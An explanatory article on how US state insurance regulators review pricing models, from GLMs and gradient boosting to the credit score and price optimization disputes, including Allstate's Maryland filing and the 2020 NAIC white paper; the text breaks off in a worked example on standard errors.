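# How insurance rate regulators learned to review machine learning pricing models

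## How insurance prices are filed and what the pricing models compute

In the United States, state governments regulate the price of car and home insurance. An insurer sends its prices, with the data and reasoning behind them, to the insurance department of each state where it sells policies, and the department's reviewers check them against that state's law. Most of the models behind those prices in 2020 were generalized linear models (GLMs), according to *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, a white paper published that year by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write common guidance. A GLM produces a table of factors showing, for example, how much a recent accident raises the price or low mileage lowers it, and a reviewer can check the table line by line. Some insurers have since turned to gradient boosting machines (GBMs) and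 other models that combine hundreds or thousands of decision trees and produce no such table, so the departments have had to work out what to ask for instead.

### The legal test for rates

The states hold this power because Congress left it to them. In 1944 the Supreme Court ruled that insurance was interstate commerce, which reversed an 1869 decision that had left regulation to the states and exposed insurers to federal antitrust law. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 returned regulation to the states and shielded insurers from the antitrust laws to the extent that states actively regulated them. By 1948 every state had a law on insurance rates, according to the NAIC's *Product Filing Review Handbook* (2024), which lists Illinois as the only state without one in 2024.

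Under these laws a rate typically must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Where a legislature has left the terms undefined, regulators generally read them this way:

- An *excessive* rate brings in more than the insurer needs for an acceptable profit. In some states no rate counts as excessive while the market is competitive.
- An *inadequate* rate is so low that the insurer could not keep charging it for long without risking insolvency.
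- A rate is *unfairly discriminatory* when customers pay different prices and differences in expected cost cannot reasonably explain the gap.

Discrimination in this sense only means telling customers apart, which insurers do routinely. Charging men more than women for car insurance is discrimination, but under the cost test it is unfair only if men do not cost more to insure. A few states restrict the use of gender or marital status regardless of cost. The Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for actuaries in this field, said in 1988 that a rate passes all three parts if it is an actuarially sound estimate of the insurer's expected future costs from taking on the risk.

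An insurer sets its price before anyone knows what the claims will cost, so one year's results do not prove that a rate was inadequate or excessive. A reviewer therefore has to judge how the insurer forecast those costs, which means judging the statistical model if the insurer used one.

Legislators have begun to add to the cost test. A model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL, 2026) keeps the three terms and lists preventing "proxy discrimination" among its purposes. The phrase usually means using a permitted characteristic as a stand-in for a protected one such as race, but legal definitions vary. A model act has legal force only in states that enact it.

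### From filing to decision

States differ on when an insurer may start charging a new price. The table lists the main types of law, with examples from the NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers’ Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart covering every state.

| Type of law | When the insurer may use new rates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the department approves them | Car insurance in California, New York and Pennsylvania |
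| File and use | Once it has filed them, sometimes after a waiting period | Car and home insurance in Texas; in Colorado, with 30 days' wait |
| Use and file | At once, with a filing to follow | Car and home insurance in Illinois, within 10 days |
| Flex rating | Without approval if the change stays within a set percentage | Casualty insurance in Rhode Island, 5 percent |
| No file | Without filing, though it must keep its supporting records | Property and casualty insurance in Wyoming, in competitive markets |

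Prior approval laws give a department the most control over rates, but many of them limit its review time with a "deemer", a provision under which rates count as approved if the department has not refused them within a set number of days. For home insurance in Pennsylvania the period is 30 days, which the department can extend by another 30. That is little time to review an unfamiliar model, and many departments had no actuary of their own when the NAIC wrote its 2020 white paper.

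In a file-and-use state, the department can still disapprove the rates after customers have been paying them for months. Such a disapproval usually affects only future prices, according to the NAIC handbook, although some states can require refunds.

Filings follow much the same steps everywhere. The insurer's actuaries prepare the rating plan, which is the set of rules and factors that determine a customer's premium, and the evidence for it. The insurer usually submits these through SERFF, an electronic system that more than 7,000 insurers and other filers use. Staff at the department first check that the filing is complete, and may reject it if it is not. A reviewer then checks whether it complies with the law and sends objections, which are formal questions or demands that the insurer must answer before the filing proceeds. The insurer can supply more evidence or change the plan, and several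 rounds of objections may follow. The department then approves or disapproves the filing, unless the insurer withdraws it first. A withdrawn filing is not recorded as a disapproval, so a count of disapprovals can understate how often reviewers stop a model.

The *Predictive Modeling Checklist* from Arizona's insurance department (DIFI) instructs insurers to file a model separately from the rates based on it. The checklist covers GLMs, GBMs, single decision trees and random forests.

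For insurers, the main drawback of this process is delay. Guidewire's *U.S. Rate Filings 101*, a primer from a company that sells pricing software, puts the gap between the data and the losses it is used to predict at a year: three months for recent claims to come in, three for the analysis, and six to reach the middle of a one-year policy. That excludes programming and regulatory review, and review can add months. Insurers also worry about disclosure because finalized filings are generally public, though many states let an insurer keep parts of a rating plan confidential as trade secrets.

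The NAIC does not decide whether a filing is approved. It runs SERFF, drafts model laws and publishes guidance, including the 2020 white paper, which sorts the information a reviewer may need into four levels of importance. The white paper states that nothing in it could change the legal standards for approving a rating plan. NAIC staff also examine models when a state asks them to. Under a draft manual for that work, NAIC (2025), the staff assume no regulatory authority, write no objections to insurers and do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model. The state decides whether a model complies with its law.

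### The generalized linear model

An insurer starts by calculating the average premium it needs. Suppose it expects $325 of claims and $50 of fixed expenses per car, spends 20 percent of each premium on commissions and other variable costs, and wants a 5 percent profit. It needs an average premium of ($325 + $50) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05), or $500 per car. Deciding how much more or less than the average to charge each customer is harder.

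The older method analyzed one characteristic at a time. In an example from the NAIC handbook, cars in the cheapest of five vehicle groups have a relativity of 0.90, so their owners pay 90 percent of the base price. Claims equal 63 percent of the premium in that group but 70 percent in the standard group, so owners in the cheapest group are paying too much, and their relativity should fall to 0.90 × 63/70, or 0.81. The method is easy to follow, but it has a known flaw. The insurer may count the same good experience twice if cautious older drivers own most of those cars and the plan already gives older drivers a discount.

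A GLM estimates all the relativities together, which corrects for such overlaps. It has three parts. The target variable is what the model predicts, such as the number of claims, the cost of a claim, or the two combined as expected claim cost per car (the "pure premium"). The linear predictor is a weighted sum of the customer's characteristics. The link function connects that sum to the prediction. Insurers commonly use a log link, which sets the sum equal to the natural logarithm of the predicted amount.

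An example shows why they like it. To keep it short, let the model predict the premium directly, with expenses and profit already inside. The base price is $500, a recent claim has the coefficient 0.336, and low annual mileage has the coefficient −0.105. For a customer with both characteristics:

ln(premium) = ln(500) + 0.336 − 0.105

Taking the exponential of both sides turns the addition into multiplication. Since e^0.336 is about 1.40 and e^−0.105 about 0.90:

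premium = $500 × 1.40 × 0.90 = $630

The factors 1.40 and 0.90 are relativities that can go directly into the rating plan. A positive coefficient means a surcharge, and a negative one means a discount. A reviewer who doubts the 1.40 can ask for the claims data behind it, and a customer who complains can learn that the recent claim added 40 percent.

This transparency has limits. The NAIC white paper treats GLMs as harder to interpret than the one-at-a-time methods they replaced, and it warns that GLM software takes the data as fully credible even when a coefficient is based on few customers. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, can reveal the problem. Insurers may also file a relativity that differs from the one the model produced. A plain GLM also applies the same 1.40 to everybody. If a recent claim is a worse sign in an older driver than in a young one, the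 modeler has to suspect this and add an interaction term, a separate coefficient for the combination.

### Decision trees, random forests and gradient boosting

Decision trees pick up such combinations without anyone specifying them. A tree divides customers into groups by a series of yes-or-no splits and predicts the average outcome in each customer's group. The software tries many possible splits and keeps those that best separate high costs from low. *Tree-based models* (Kovach-Orr and Meimand, 2021), a talk to regulators by two data scientists at Verisk, a company that sells rating products to insurers, showed a tree that first split 2.5 million records at 150 horsepower. The next split separated 50,000 compact vans from the rest of the 350,000 records below 150 horsepower.

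Kloese (2021), in *Random Forest Models*, a presentation by an actuary on the NAIC's staff, used a smaller tree. It splits first on whether the driver has a prior claim and then on whether the driver is under 20, which leaves four predicted amounts:

| | Under 20 | 20 or older |
|---|---|---|
| Prior claim | $20 | $16 |
| No prior claim | $14 | $6 |

Even a tree this easy to read has no single relativity for age. Being under 20 multiplies the prediction by 1.25 for drivers with a prior claim ($20 compared with $16) and by 2.33 for drivers without one ($14 compared with $6).

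A single tree also predicts rather poorly, because a slightly different set of customers can produce quite different splits. A random forest deals with this by averaging many trees. The software grows each tree on a different random sample of the records and considers only a random subset of the characteristics at each split, so the trees differ. In Kloese's example, a 22-year-old with no prior claims drives a five-year-old car worth $15,000. One tree splits on prior claims and then on the age of the car, and predicts $10. Another splits on the driver's age and then on the value of the car, and predicts $15. The forest predicts the average, $12.50.

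The randomness has a purpose that a formula in Kovach-Orr and Meimand's talk makes plain. If each tree's prediction has variance σ², any two trees have correlation ρ, and the forest holds B trees, then the variance of the average is

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / B

Adding trees shrinks the second term toward zero but does not change the first. If the correlation between trees is 0.3, the forest keeps at least 30 percent of a single tree's variance, however many trees it has. Only making the trees less correlated can lower that limit.

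A gradient boosting machine builds its trees in sequence. It starts from a constant prediction, measures the errors, fits a small tree to those errors, adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction, and repeats. Kovach-Orr and Meimand compared this to people correcting one another's guesses of how much someone weighs. Sam guesses 215 for someone who weighs 200, and 130 for someone who weighs 145. A colleague who notices that Sam guesses too high for heavy people and too low for light ones can correct his guesses, and someone else can then correct the colleague's.

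With a log link, the finished model has this form:

ln(premium) = starting value + learning rate × (tree 1 + tree 2 + … + last tree)

Here each "tree" stands for the number that the tree gives for this particular customer. The learning rate, also known as shrinkage, scales down every tree's contribution so that no single correction goes too far; Google's *Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, a page from the company's machine learning course, describes it as a guard against fitting the data too closely. Take a starting value of ln(500), a learning rate of 0.1 and two trees that give 0.8 and −0.3:

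ln(premium) = ln(500) + 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = ln(500) + 0.05

premium = $500 × e^0.05 ≈ $526

The first tree alone would raise the price to about $542, and the second lowers it. Without the learning rate, the two together would have produced about $824. Typical learning rates are even smaller, 0.01 or 0.001 according to Kovach-Orr and Meimand, so it takes a great many trees to change the price noticeably.

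Insurers accept the complexity because the predictions can be better. The two Verisk scientists told regulators that boosted trees have been part of US commercial auto pricing since 2018. Verisk, which sells a boosted model for vehicles, measured its performance on test data using the Gini index, which shows how well a model ranks risks from cheap to costly. The model scored 33.4, about 10 percent higher than the existing plan's 30.3.

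### Overfitting, holdout data and lift charts

A model that keeps correcting its own errors will eventually fit patterns that are due to chance. If three owners of green hatchbacks happened to crash in 2019, a tree can raise the price of insuring green hatchbacks. This is called overfitting, which means the model matches the data it was built on so closely that it predicts new cases badly. GBMs are even more prone to overfitting than random forests, according to *Non-GLM Model Documentation*, a presentation by three NAIC actuaries (Kloese, Yu and Perez, 2024).

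The standard check compares the model's predictions with holdout data, which are records the modeler did not use to fit the model. Some modelers divide their data into two parts, one for fitting and one for testing. Others add a third part for adjusting the model before the final test. *Appendix B-Trees* (2022), the NAIC's guidance on random forests and GBMs, tells reviewers to find out how the insurer divided the data and whether anyone looked at the test data before the final test.

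If the modeler chooses the holdout records at random, a model of weather damage can look more accurate than it is, because houses hit by the same hailstorm end up in both the training and holdout data. Kovach-Orr and Meimand recommended testing such models on other years or other places, for instance by fitting on 2014 to 2018 and testing on 2019 and 2020.

Insurers usually present the result as a lift chart, which the NAIC white paper calls a quantile plot. The modeler sorts the holdout customers by predicted cost, divides them into groups of equal size, often ten, and plots each group's average predicted and actual costs. Actual costs should rise with predicted costs from each group to the next. The gap between the lowest and highest groups, called the lift, should be wide, because a model that cannot separate low-risk customers from high-risk ones is of little use for pricing.

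A lift chart measures how well a model predicts as a whole, so a model can have a good chart even if one of its characteristics is meaningless. Kloese and colleagues added 100 columns of random numbers to a dataset and built a GLM. Seven of the columns passed the usual test of statistical significance, about as many as chance would produce. They then built a model that included the two best-looking random columns and reported that its lift chart, which had ten groups, "doesn't look that bad". Insurers sometimes answer a question about one characteristic by pointing to the overall chart, but this experiment shows that the chart is not enough and that each characteristic needs its own justification.

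### In what sense a boosted model is opaque

A GBM used for rating is normally a fixed calculation that does not change once the modeler has finished, and the same customer gets the same price every time. People often call such models black boxes, but it is possible to see inside them. Kovach-Orr and Meimand told regulators that the software can print out every decision in every tree, although there are thousands of them.

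A GBM lacks the short table. In the example above, the first tree multiplies the price by e^0.08, about 1.083, and the second by e^−0.03, about 0.970, but each factor applies only to customers who share a particular combination of characteristics. The driver's age may enter into hundreds of these combinations, with a different effect in each, so nobody can look up what age does to the price. Reading the trees one at a time does not help much either, because each tree after the first describes the errors left by the trees before it. Kloese and colleagues warned that single trees in a GBM can therefore look counterintuitive.

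The same property makes the arithmetic hard to audit. A reviewer with a GLM's coefficients and link function can reproduce every factor in the plan and use lookup tables to recalculate premiums for many customers. Kloese pointed out that fully documenting a random forest means providing a diagram or a set of if-then statements for every tree, and that a full audit would involve a significant amount of programming. A reviewer can spot-check a few sample customers tree by tree, which shows whether the insurer's system computes what the filing describes but not whether the prices are fair. Under the law, fairness depends on whether differences in price follow differences in cost, and reviewers have traditionally checked this one characteristic at a time. For a GBM, they have to rely on plots that estimate a characteristic's average effect, or on other indirect evidence.

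## Credit scores and price optimization: earlier disputes over undisclosed pricing models

Insurance departments had trouble reviewing pricing models long before insurers filed boosted ones. The first dispute was over credit scores, and the second was over "price optimization", which means setting prices partly by how customers are likely to react to them. Much of the mathematics was no harder than a GLM's, but reviewers struggled because insurers and vendors kept the formulas secret, and sometimes because nobody had told them a model was in use.

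### Credit-based insurance scores

A credit-based insurance score is a number calculated from a person's borrowing history. Insurers use it to predict claims, not whether the customer will pay the premium. It is based on much of the same information as an ordinary credit score, such as missed payments, bankruptcies and how close the person is to their credit limits. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, introduced the first modern version for home insurance in 1993 and one for cars in 1995, according to *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a Federal Trade Commission report to Congress. By the time of the report, the fifteen largest car insurers all used such scores.

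To build an insurance credit score, a vendor takes policies whose losses are already known, looks up each customer's credit record from the start of the policy period, and fits a model that relates the credit records to the losses. Vendors often predict the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Premiums already reflect factors such as age and driving history, so a group with a high loss ratio costs more than those factors predicted, and the vendor can look for the reason in the credit records.

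Some insurers use the score to assign a customer to a pool with its own base price, and others use it as a rating factor. Suppose the rating plan gives scores between 600 and 649 a relativity of 1.20. If the customer who paid $630 in the earlier GLM example has a score of 620, the price rises to $756. A reviewer can check the 1.20 against claims data but can't tell from the plan why this customer scored 620. The score comes from a sub-model, a model whose output is an input to the main one. Dorothy Andrews, a statistician who reviewed filings for regulators, said on the website of the consumer group United Policyholders that reviewers also wanted to be sure no ingredient of the score appeared elsewhere in the plan. If one did, the insurer might charge for it twice.

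Vendors and insurers kept the formulas secret because they compete to predict claims more accurately. An insurer that can identify customers whom its rivals overcharge can win them with a slightly lower price, as Progressive did in the early 1990s. Some states required insurers to publish their scoring models. Insurers told the FTC that most of them responded by using different models in those states, so that competitors elsewhere would learn less. But ChoicePoint, Fair Isaac's main rival, published its car insurance model.

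The evidence that scores predict losses is strong. The FTC obtained records from five insurers with 27 percent of the car insurance market and sorted drivers into ten equal groups by score. Insurers paid nearly twice as much in property damage claims for the lowest-scoring group as for the highest. After the FTC adjusted for age, driving history and other standard factors, the ratio was still 1.7. These records call for some caution because the insurers had first supplied them for a study commissioned by the industry's trade associations, but a separate claims database showed a similar pattern. Scores are much less informative about individuals, since even the lowest-scoring group made only 12 collision claims a year per hundred cars.

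Nobody had established why credit scores predicted claims, and the FTC found too little evidence to choose among several explanations. Consumer groups objected that if insurers did not have to show a connection, they could price on hair color. In a statement from the Consumer Federation of America (2007), Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice called the FTC's study "simply advocacy for insurers". The cost test in most rating laws does not obviously require an explanation, since a stable correlation can satisfy it.

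The FTC also tested whether scores were acting as a proxy for race. Using them raised the average predicted cost of African American customers by 10 percent and of Hispanic customers by 4.2 percent. When the FTC added race, ethnicity and neighborhood income to the model, so that the score could no longer pick up cost differences associated with those characteristics, the increases fell to 8.9 and 3.5 percent. By this measure the proxy effect was small, at 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points. The FTC also tried and failed to build a score that predicted about as well with smaller gaps between groups.

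By June 2006, 48 states had acted on credit scoring. Twenty-seven had copied or closely followed a 2002 model act from NCOIL, which barred insurers from raising a rate or refusing a policy solely because of credit information. The act also required insurers to tell customers when credit had counted against them and to file their scoring models with the insurance department. Hawaii banned the use of credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts prevented its use through their rate reviews.

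### Nevada's line-by-line review

Nevada adopted a law based on the NCOIL act in 2003, and its insurance department enforced the filing requirement strictly. In a presentation titled *Review of Predictive Models*, Gennady Stolyarov, the department's lead actuary for property and casualty insurance, told modelers that his staff could not approve a model without seeing it, and that it had to be filed through SERFF. A vendor could ask the department to keep the formula from the public but could not withhold it from reviewers. In June 2009, the department began a thorough review of every credit model it knew of. It had completed 35 reviews by the time of the presentation, and many of the models had changed as a result.

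A good lift chart for the whole model did not satisfy the department. Reviewers went through the variables one at a time, asked for premiums and losses for each, and asked what each had to do with financial responsibility. They also asked themselves whether they could defend a variable to a customer or legislator who challenged it. Stolyarov listed treatments that had failed across the board, among them:

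- charging more to people who had bought a car outright than to people with a car loan
- treating missing information as worse than the worst known value
- penalizing a customer for paying off a mortgage, or for owing nothing on an open credit card
- rewarding late payments
- charging a driver more because of the neighbors' ages, incomes or education

The department could not rebuild a multivariate model such as a GLM, and Stolyarov listed its tools as Excel, a TI-83 Plus calculator and the mind. The department required insurers to supply the raw premiums and losses used in the model, its assumptions and formulas, and the relativities it produced alongside those the insurer had chosen. Checking loss ratios one variable at a time can count the same effect twice, as can setting relativities that way. The approach also depends on reviewers being able to read the whole model, which is realistic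 for a scorecard but much less so for a model with a thousand trees.

### How price optimization works

Credit scores are meant to predict claims. Price optimization adds a second kind of model, which predicts whether a customer will stay. The premium that an insurer's cost analysis supports is called the indicated premium. Insurers have always departed from it somewhat, for example to avoid losing customers after a large increase. They used to make these adjustments by judgment and for broad groups, such as everyone in a territory. Software now lets them estimate how a much smaller group, or even one person, would react to a price change.

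Suppose Ann and Bob each cost an insurer $900 a year in expected claims and expenses. Ann rarely compares prices, while Bob compares them every year. The insurer is choosing between a premium of $1,000 and $1,100.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of renewing at $1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Chance of renewing at $1,100 | 93% | 40% |
| Expected profit at $1,000 | $95 | $90 |
| Expected profit at $1,100 | $186 | $80 |

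An insurer that maximizes expected profit charges Ann $1,100 and Bob $1,000, although Ann costs the insurer no more than Bob does.

The consulting firm Towers Watson distinguished three kinds of price optimization, according to the NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015). In "ratebook" optimization, the software adjusts the ordinary factors in the rating plan, and everyone with the same characteristics still pays the same price. "Individual" optimization sets a price for each policy from its cost and the customer's expected demand. A "hybrid" plan adds a new factor based on the demand model to the cost-based plan. Insurers said the criticism applied to individual optimization and not to the ratebook kind they used.

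The Casualty Actuarial Society argued that optimization could make prices more stable and reduce an insurer's costs in the long run. The Consumer Federation of America replied that there was no evidence for either claim, and warned that people with few alternatives, particularly the poor, would pay more. The NAIC collected surveys, but they did not clearly show who would pay more. In one, 21 percent of households with incomes below $20,000 had shopped for car insurance in the past year, compared with 26 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. In another, low-income customers were the most likely to have compared prices when they last bought a policy. Black respondents shopped more than any other racial or ethnic group.

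Regulators did not know how many insurers were using price optimization. In a 2013 survey by Earnix, which sells optimization software, 45 percent of large insurers said they used some form of it, yet state regulators reported few filings that mentioned it. In October 2014, Maryland became the first state to act against the practice when it issued a bulletin. Its insurance department told Insurance Journal that it did "not yet know the full extent of the practice" (*Maryland Insurers Using 'Price Optimization' Ordered to File Corrective Action Plan*, 2014).

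### The equal-risk principle

Other states followed within months. Ohio, California and Florida told insurers to remove price optimization from their rates. New York sent insurers a list of questions, and Vermont required them to disclose any factor unrelated to risk. The NAIC's Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Task Force (CASTF), which wrote the 2020 white paper on predictive models, adopted its price optimization paper in November 2015. By then, 15 states and the District of Columbia had issued bulletins or stated a policy.

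CASTF did not try to define price optimization, because companies used the term for too many things. It recommended a principle instead: two customers with the same risk profile should pay the same premium for the same coverage. It also named four practices that it considered inconsistent with the ban on unfair discrimination:

- using price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers react to a price change
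- using a customer's propensity to shop for insurance
- adjusting an individual's price for the likelihood that they will stay
- using a customer's propensity to ask questions or file complaints

The paper still allowed insurers to cap increases for a time, so that a customer reached the full new price over several renewals. They could also choose a rate between the current and the indicated one, provided the choice reflected expected losses and expenses. CASTF also drafted questions for reviewers, including what a model was built to maximize. It conceded that regulators "do not currently have the data necessary for an independent evaluation" of most insurers' modeling.

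The principle's weak point is the definition of a risk profile, which CASTF took to be the characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan. If the plan sorts customers finely enough, hardly any two have the same profile, and the insurer can satisfy the principle whatever it charges them. CASTF partly anticipated this and advised against classes too small to be statistically reliable. According to Bressler's *Price Optimization*, a law firm's note, Pennsylvania's version applied to customers of the same class and "essentially the same hazard". The state later relied on the principle in a dispute over customers whose data were missing.

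### Allstate's Maryland filing

In 2013, before any of these bulletins, Allstate asked Maryland to approve a new step in its car insurance plan called Complementary Group Rating (CGR). The company had built a new generalized linear model (GLM) of expected losses and thought it more accurate than the old one. The two models differed by thousands of dollars for some customers, so Allstate proposed to move people gradually to the new rates.

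Allstate did this with one extra multiplier, the CGR factor. If the existing plan gives a premium of $1,000 and the new model indicates $1,300, a factor of 1.30 applies the full increase, while a factor of 1.05 raises the premium to $1,050, a sixth of the increase. Allstate assigned the factor by "micro-segment", a combination of the customer's territory, years with a previous insurer, and the gender and exact birthdate of the oldest driver. Allstate (2016) told Colorado's reviewers that its choice of these characteristics was somewhat arbitrary. It wanted to approximate the policy number, which its systems could not use directly, so the segments were meant to be nearly as small as single policies.

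Allstate chose each factor to maximize the number of vehicles it expected to keep insuring across all its customers, while keeping the price between the current and indicated premiums, limiting the percentage change, and holding total revenue constant. It estimated the number of vehicles using models of customer retention. The main model's inputs included the current premium, the expected change in premium, and how many times the customer had renewed.

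The company denied that this was price optimization. It told Louisiana's insurance department that the old and new premiums were both actuarially sound, so any price between them was sound too (Allstate 2015). It added that keeping customers saves money. If acquiring business costs 15 percent of premium and renewing it costs 5 percent, raising the share of renewals from 90 to 92 percent lowers average expenses from 6.0 to 5.8 percent of premium. That saving is real, but it comes from the whole book of business and does not explain why one customer's premium should move further toward the indicated price than another's. Richard Piazza, Louisiana's chief actuary, thought the plan was a form of price optimization because the increase depended on the probability that the customer would leave.

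Louisiana also asked whether customers who posed identical risks could pay different rates. Allstate answered that they could receive different CGR factors if they fell into different micro-segments, but that it checked for such cases and had found none. It counted two customers as identical only if they matched on every characteristic in both the rating plan and the new loss model, and it called such a match extremely unlikely.

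Some criticism of the plan overstated how much it would change prices. The Consumer Federation of America (2014) found about 100,000 micro-segments in Allstate's Wisconsin filing and warned of factors ranging from a 90 percent discount to an 800 percent increase. Those were the limits of a table that Allstate had deliberately made wide for future use. In the Louisiana filing, the factors Allstate would have applied ranged from 0.78 to 1.47, or from a 22 percent discount to a 47 percent increase.

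### What the customer records showed

Maryland's reviewers asked Allstate for more information than it had first submitted, and the company supplied the premiums of 92,792 policies. Each policy's record gave the current premium, the indicated premium and the premium Allstate proposed to charge, along with the four characteristics behind the micro-segment. Years later, reporters at The Markup, a news organization, found the records in Maryland's public filing database and analyzed them with Consumer Reports. The Markup's *How We Analyzed Allstate’s Car Insurance Algorithm* (2020) describes the method. The analysts left out 70 policies they could not match to census data by zip code.

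The analysts first fitted a linear regression that predicted the proposed premium from the current and indicated premiums. The current premium had a coefficient of 0.94 and the indicated premium only 0.12, so the proposal kept most customers close to what they were already paying. The regression did not fit one cluster of customers, who faced increases above 9.5 percent, so the analysts divided all customers into three groups.

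| Proposed change | Policies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No change, or a cut of up to 0.5 percent | 48,700 | 52.5% |
| Increase of up to 5 percent | 42,191 | 45.5% |
| Increase of 9.5 to 20 percent | 1,831 | 2.0% |

Next they trained a decision tree on 80 percent of the records to predict a customer's group. With only three levels of splits, it classified 99.69 percent of the remaining records correctly. The tree separated small increases from large ones mostly by current premium. Customers who paid more than $1,883.97 for six months and were due an increase of at least $381 could see their premiums rise by up to 20 percent, while Allstate capped the others' increases at about 5 percent.

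Allstate's new model indicated an increase of about 22 percent for each of two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County, one paying $2,617 and the other $814. Allstate proposed to raise the first man's premium by 20 percent, or $522, and the second's by 4.8 percent, or $39.

The Markup's description of the result as a "suckers list" of big spenders is only partly fair, because the two men were not equal risks. Their indicated premiums were roughly $3,185 and $992, and the man with the larger increase would still have paid slightly less than his expected costs justified. Judged against expected costs, Allstate's treatment of customers it was already overcharging looks worse. Allstate estimated that their premiums were too high by a median of $150, but it offered them a median cut of $1.92. One customer paying $6,149.75 had an indicated premium of $1,795.52 and would have saved $5.83. *Suckers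 List* (2020), The Markup's accompanying news story, put the lost discounts at more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

Middle-aged drivers, men and people in zip codes where at least 75 percent of residents were nonwhite were overrepresented among customers facing the large increases. The records did not include anyone's race, so the last finding applies to neighborhoods rather than individual drivers. The analysts also could not examine the retention models. Because Allstate set separate limits on price changes, they could not tell from the proposed premiums alone how much of the pattern came from the models and how much from the limits.

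Allstate declined to answer detailed questions. It did not dispute the statistics, although The Markup had sent it the code months earlier. A spokesperson said the company's plans complied with state law and that the proposal had aimed to "minimize customer disruption". She called the reporting misleading because Allstate had never used the plan.

### The decision, and what the public record left out

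Maryland had refused the plan in May 2014. Geoffrey Cabin, the regulator who signed the refusal letter, wrote that Allstate was failing to limit increases in a way that "treats all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally". Allstate then withdrew the filing, and the public database lists it as withdrawn. In February 2015 the company told Louisiana that no state had disapproved the new loss model and CGR, and listed Maryland among the states where it had withdrawn them.

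The letter was missing from the public file. A reporter filed a records request for it (Sankin, 2019, *Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*), and the department replied that it did not have it. The Markup obtained a copy after asking again.

Other states made different decisions on similar plans. Florida objected to basing a premium on a customer's "modeled reaction to rate changes", and Colorado and Utah said they had made Allstate remove the retention models. Georgia rejected a renamed version in 2019. In its response to Georgia, Allstate (2019) said it had built the retention model as a GLM with a penalty that drops weak variables. The several departments that found the model objectionable therefore already knew how to read models of its kind. Arkansas allowed such models because its law banned only discrimination on grounds such as race and national origin. New Mexico had approved Allstate's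 filing without reviewing it, which was its normal practice, and officials there did not know whether the filing contained a retention model.

In 2016, California began investigating whether Allstate had used price optimization to select rates that the state had already approved, according to Allstate's *Respondents’ Motion to Compel Discovery Against the California Department of Insurance*. The two sides had agreed to mediation by early 2022, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022).

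Outsiders could analyze the Maryland plan without seeing its formula because they had each customer's premium before and after. Anyone can repeat the analysis with the data and code in The Markup's *investigation-allstates-algorithm*. But of the hundreds of Allstate filings the reporters examined, only the Maryland filing included these customer premiums. Allstate's plans in at least ten other states mentioned a retention model, and the company would not tell the reporters whether those models worked the same way.

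## The 2020 NAIC white paper on reviewing GLM rating plans

Before the white paper, each department decided for itself what to ask about a pricing model. Nevada had a demanding set of questions for credit scores, while many departments had no actuary to write such questions. In December 2017 the NAIC's Big Data Working Group, a committee of state regulators, circulated a proposal to help states review the models behind car and home insurance prices. As a result, CASTF, the task force that had written the price optimization paper, was assigned to add best practices for reviewing models to the NAIC's handbook and to draft guidance on what information states should request when an insurer bases its rates on a complex model. CASTF did both in *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*.

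### Drafting and legal status

CASTF released a first draft in the fall of 2018. Regulators from Arizona, Louisiana, Maine, Minnesota, Nevada, New Jersey and Texas worked on the revisions, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2019), a packet of meeting papers. A second draft in May 2019 drew eight comment letters. The drafters released another that October, with a spreadsheet giving their reasons for each change they made or declined to make. Meanwhile, the task force held a book club by phone to study the subject. In July 2019 Dorothy Andrews, the statistician who had reviewed filings for regulators, led a discussion of an article called "On Being a Data Skeptic".

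After one more draft in June 2020, CASTF adopted the white paper on September 15. CASTF's parent committee adopted it on December 8, and the full NAIC did so in April 2021.

The white paper is nonbinding guidance. CASTF wrote that its best practices were "not intended to create standards for filings", and it left each state to adapt them to its own laws and staff. A prior approval state can ask insurers the paper's questions, and a department with less power over rates can use them to train reviewers. CASTF avoided setting standards even on technical points. When Connecticut's representative asked what share of the data an insurer should hold out for testing, Phil Vigliaturo of Minnesota, who chaired the task force's calls, said he did not want to impose standards that amounted to rulemaking, and the final text gives no percentage.

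### The four levels of information

Most of the white paper is an appendix of 79 "information elements", items a reviewer may need when an insurer files a car or home rating plan based on a GLM. Each has a level of importance and, in most cases, a comment on how to use it. CASTF estimated that insurers should already have more than half of this information in their records.

| Level | When a reviewer needs it | Items | Examples |
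|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To begin the review | 33 | The type of model; the treatment of missing data; a plain-language list of every characteristic in the rating plan |
| 2 | To continue, for all but the most basic models | 23 | The model's coefficients; tests of its stability over time; the spread of premium changes among current customers |
| 3 | When Levels 1 and 2 leave concerns unresolved | 15 | Correlations between the variables; a rational explanation for each one; a means of calculating a customer's premium |
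| 4 | When serious concerns remain | 8 | Variables the insurer considered and rejected; 5 to 10 sample records with the model's output; access to the people who built the model |

Ideally, an insurer includes the Level 1 information in its first submission, and an insurer that wants a quick decision may also include the Level 2 information. Three of the Level 1 items are reminders to the reviewer, such as one to know the state's confidentiality law.

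Three state actuaries, Hintikka, Darby and Stolyarov (2021), noted in a presentation on the white paper that all six items on sub-models are at Level 1. A reviewer who finds a credit score in a rating plan should therefore start by getting the vendor's name, the score's version and variables, and the source of the data. Earlier approval of the same score may shorten the review but does not guarantee approval.

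Two other items reflect the dispute over price optimization. CASTF wanted the list of rejected variables partly to find any that predicted losses but were dropped by the insurer for reasons unrelated to cost. It also told reviewers to ask how an insurer would soften the effect of new rates on existing customers, which Allstate had said was the purpose of its plan. Some methods of softening the effect weaken the connection between premium and expected cost so much that some states may consider them unfairly discriminatory.

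### Checking coefficients, p-values and predictions

Take the two relativities from the earlier GLM example, 1.40 for a recent claim and 0.90 for low mileage, and suppose the insurer reports these standard errors:

| | Recent claim | Low mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | 0.336 | −0.105 |
| Standard error | 0.10 | 0.08 |
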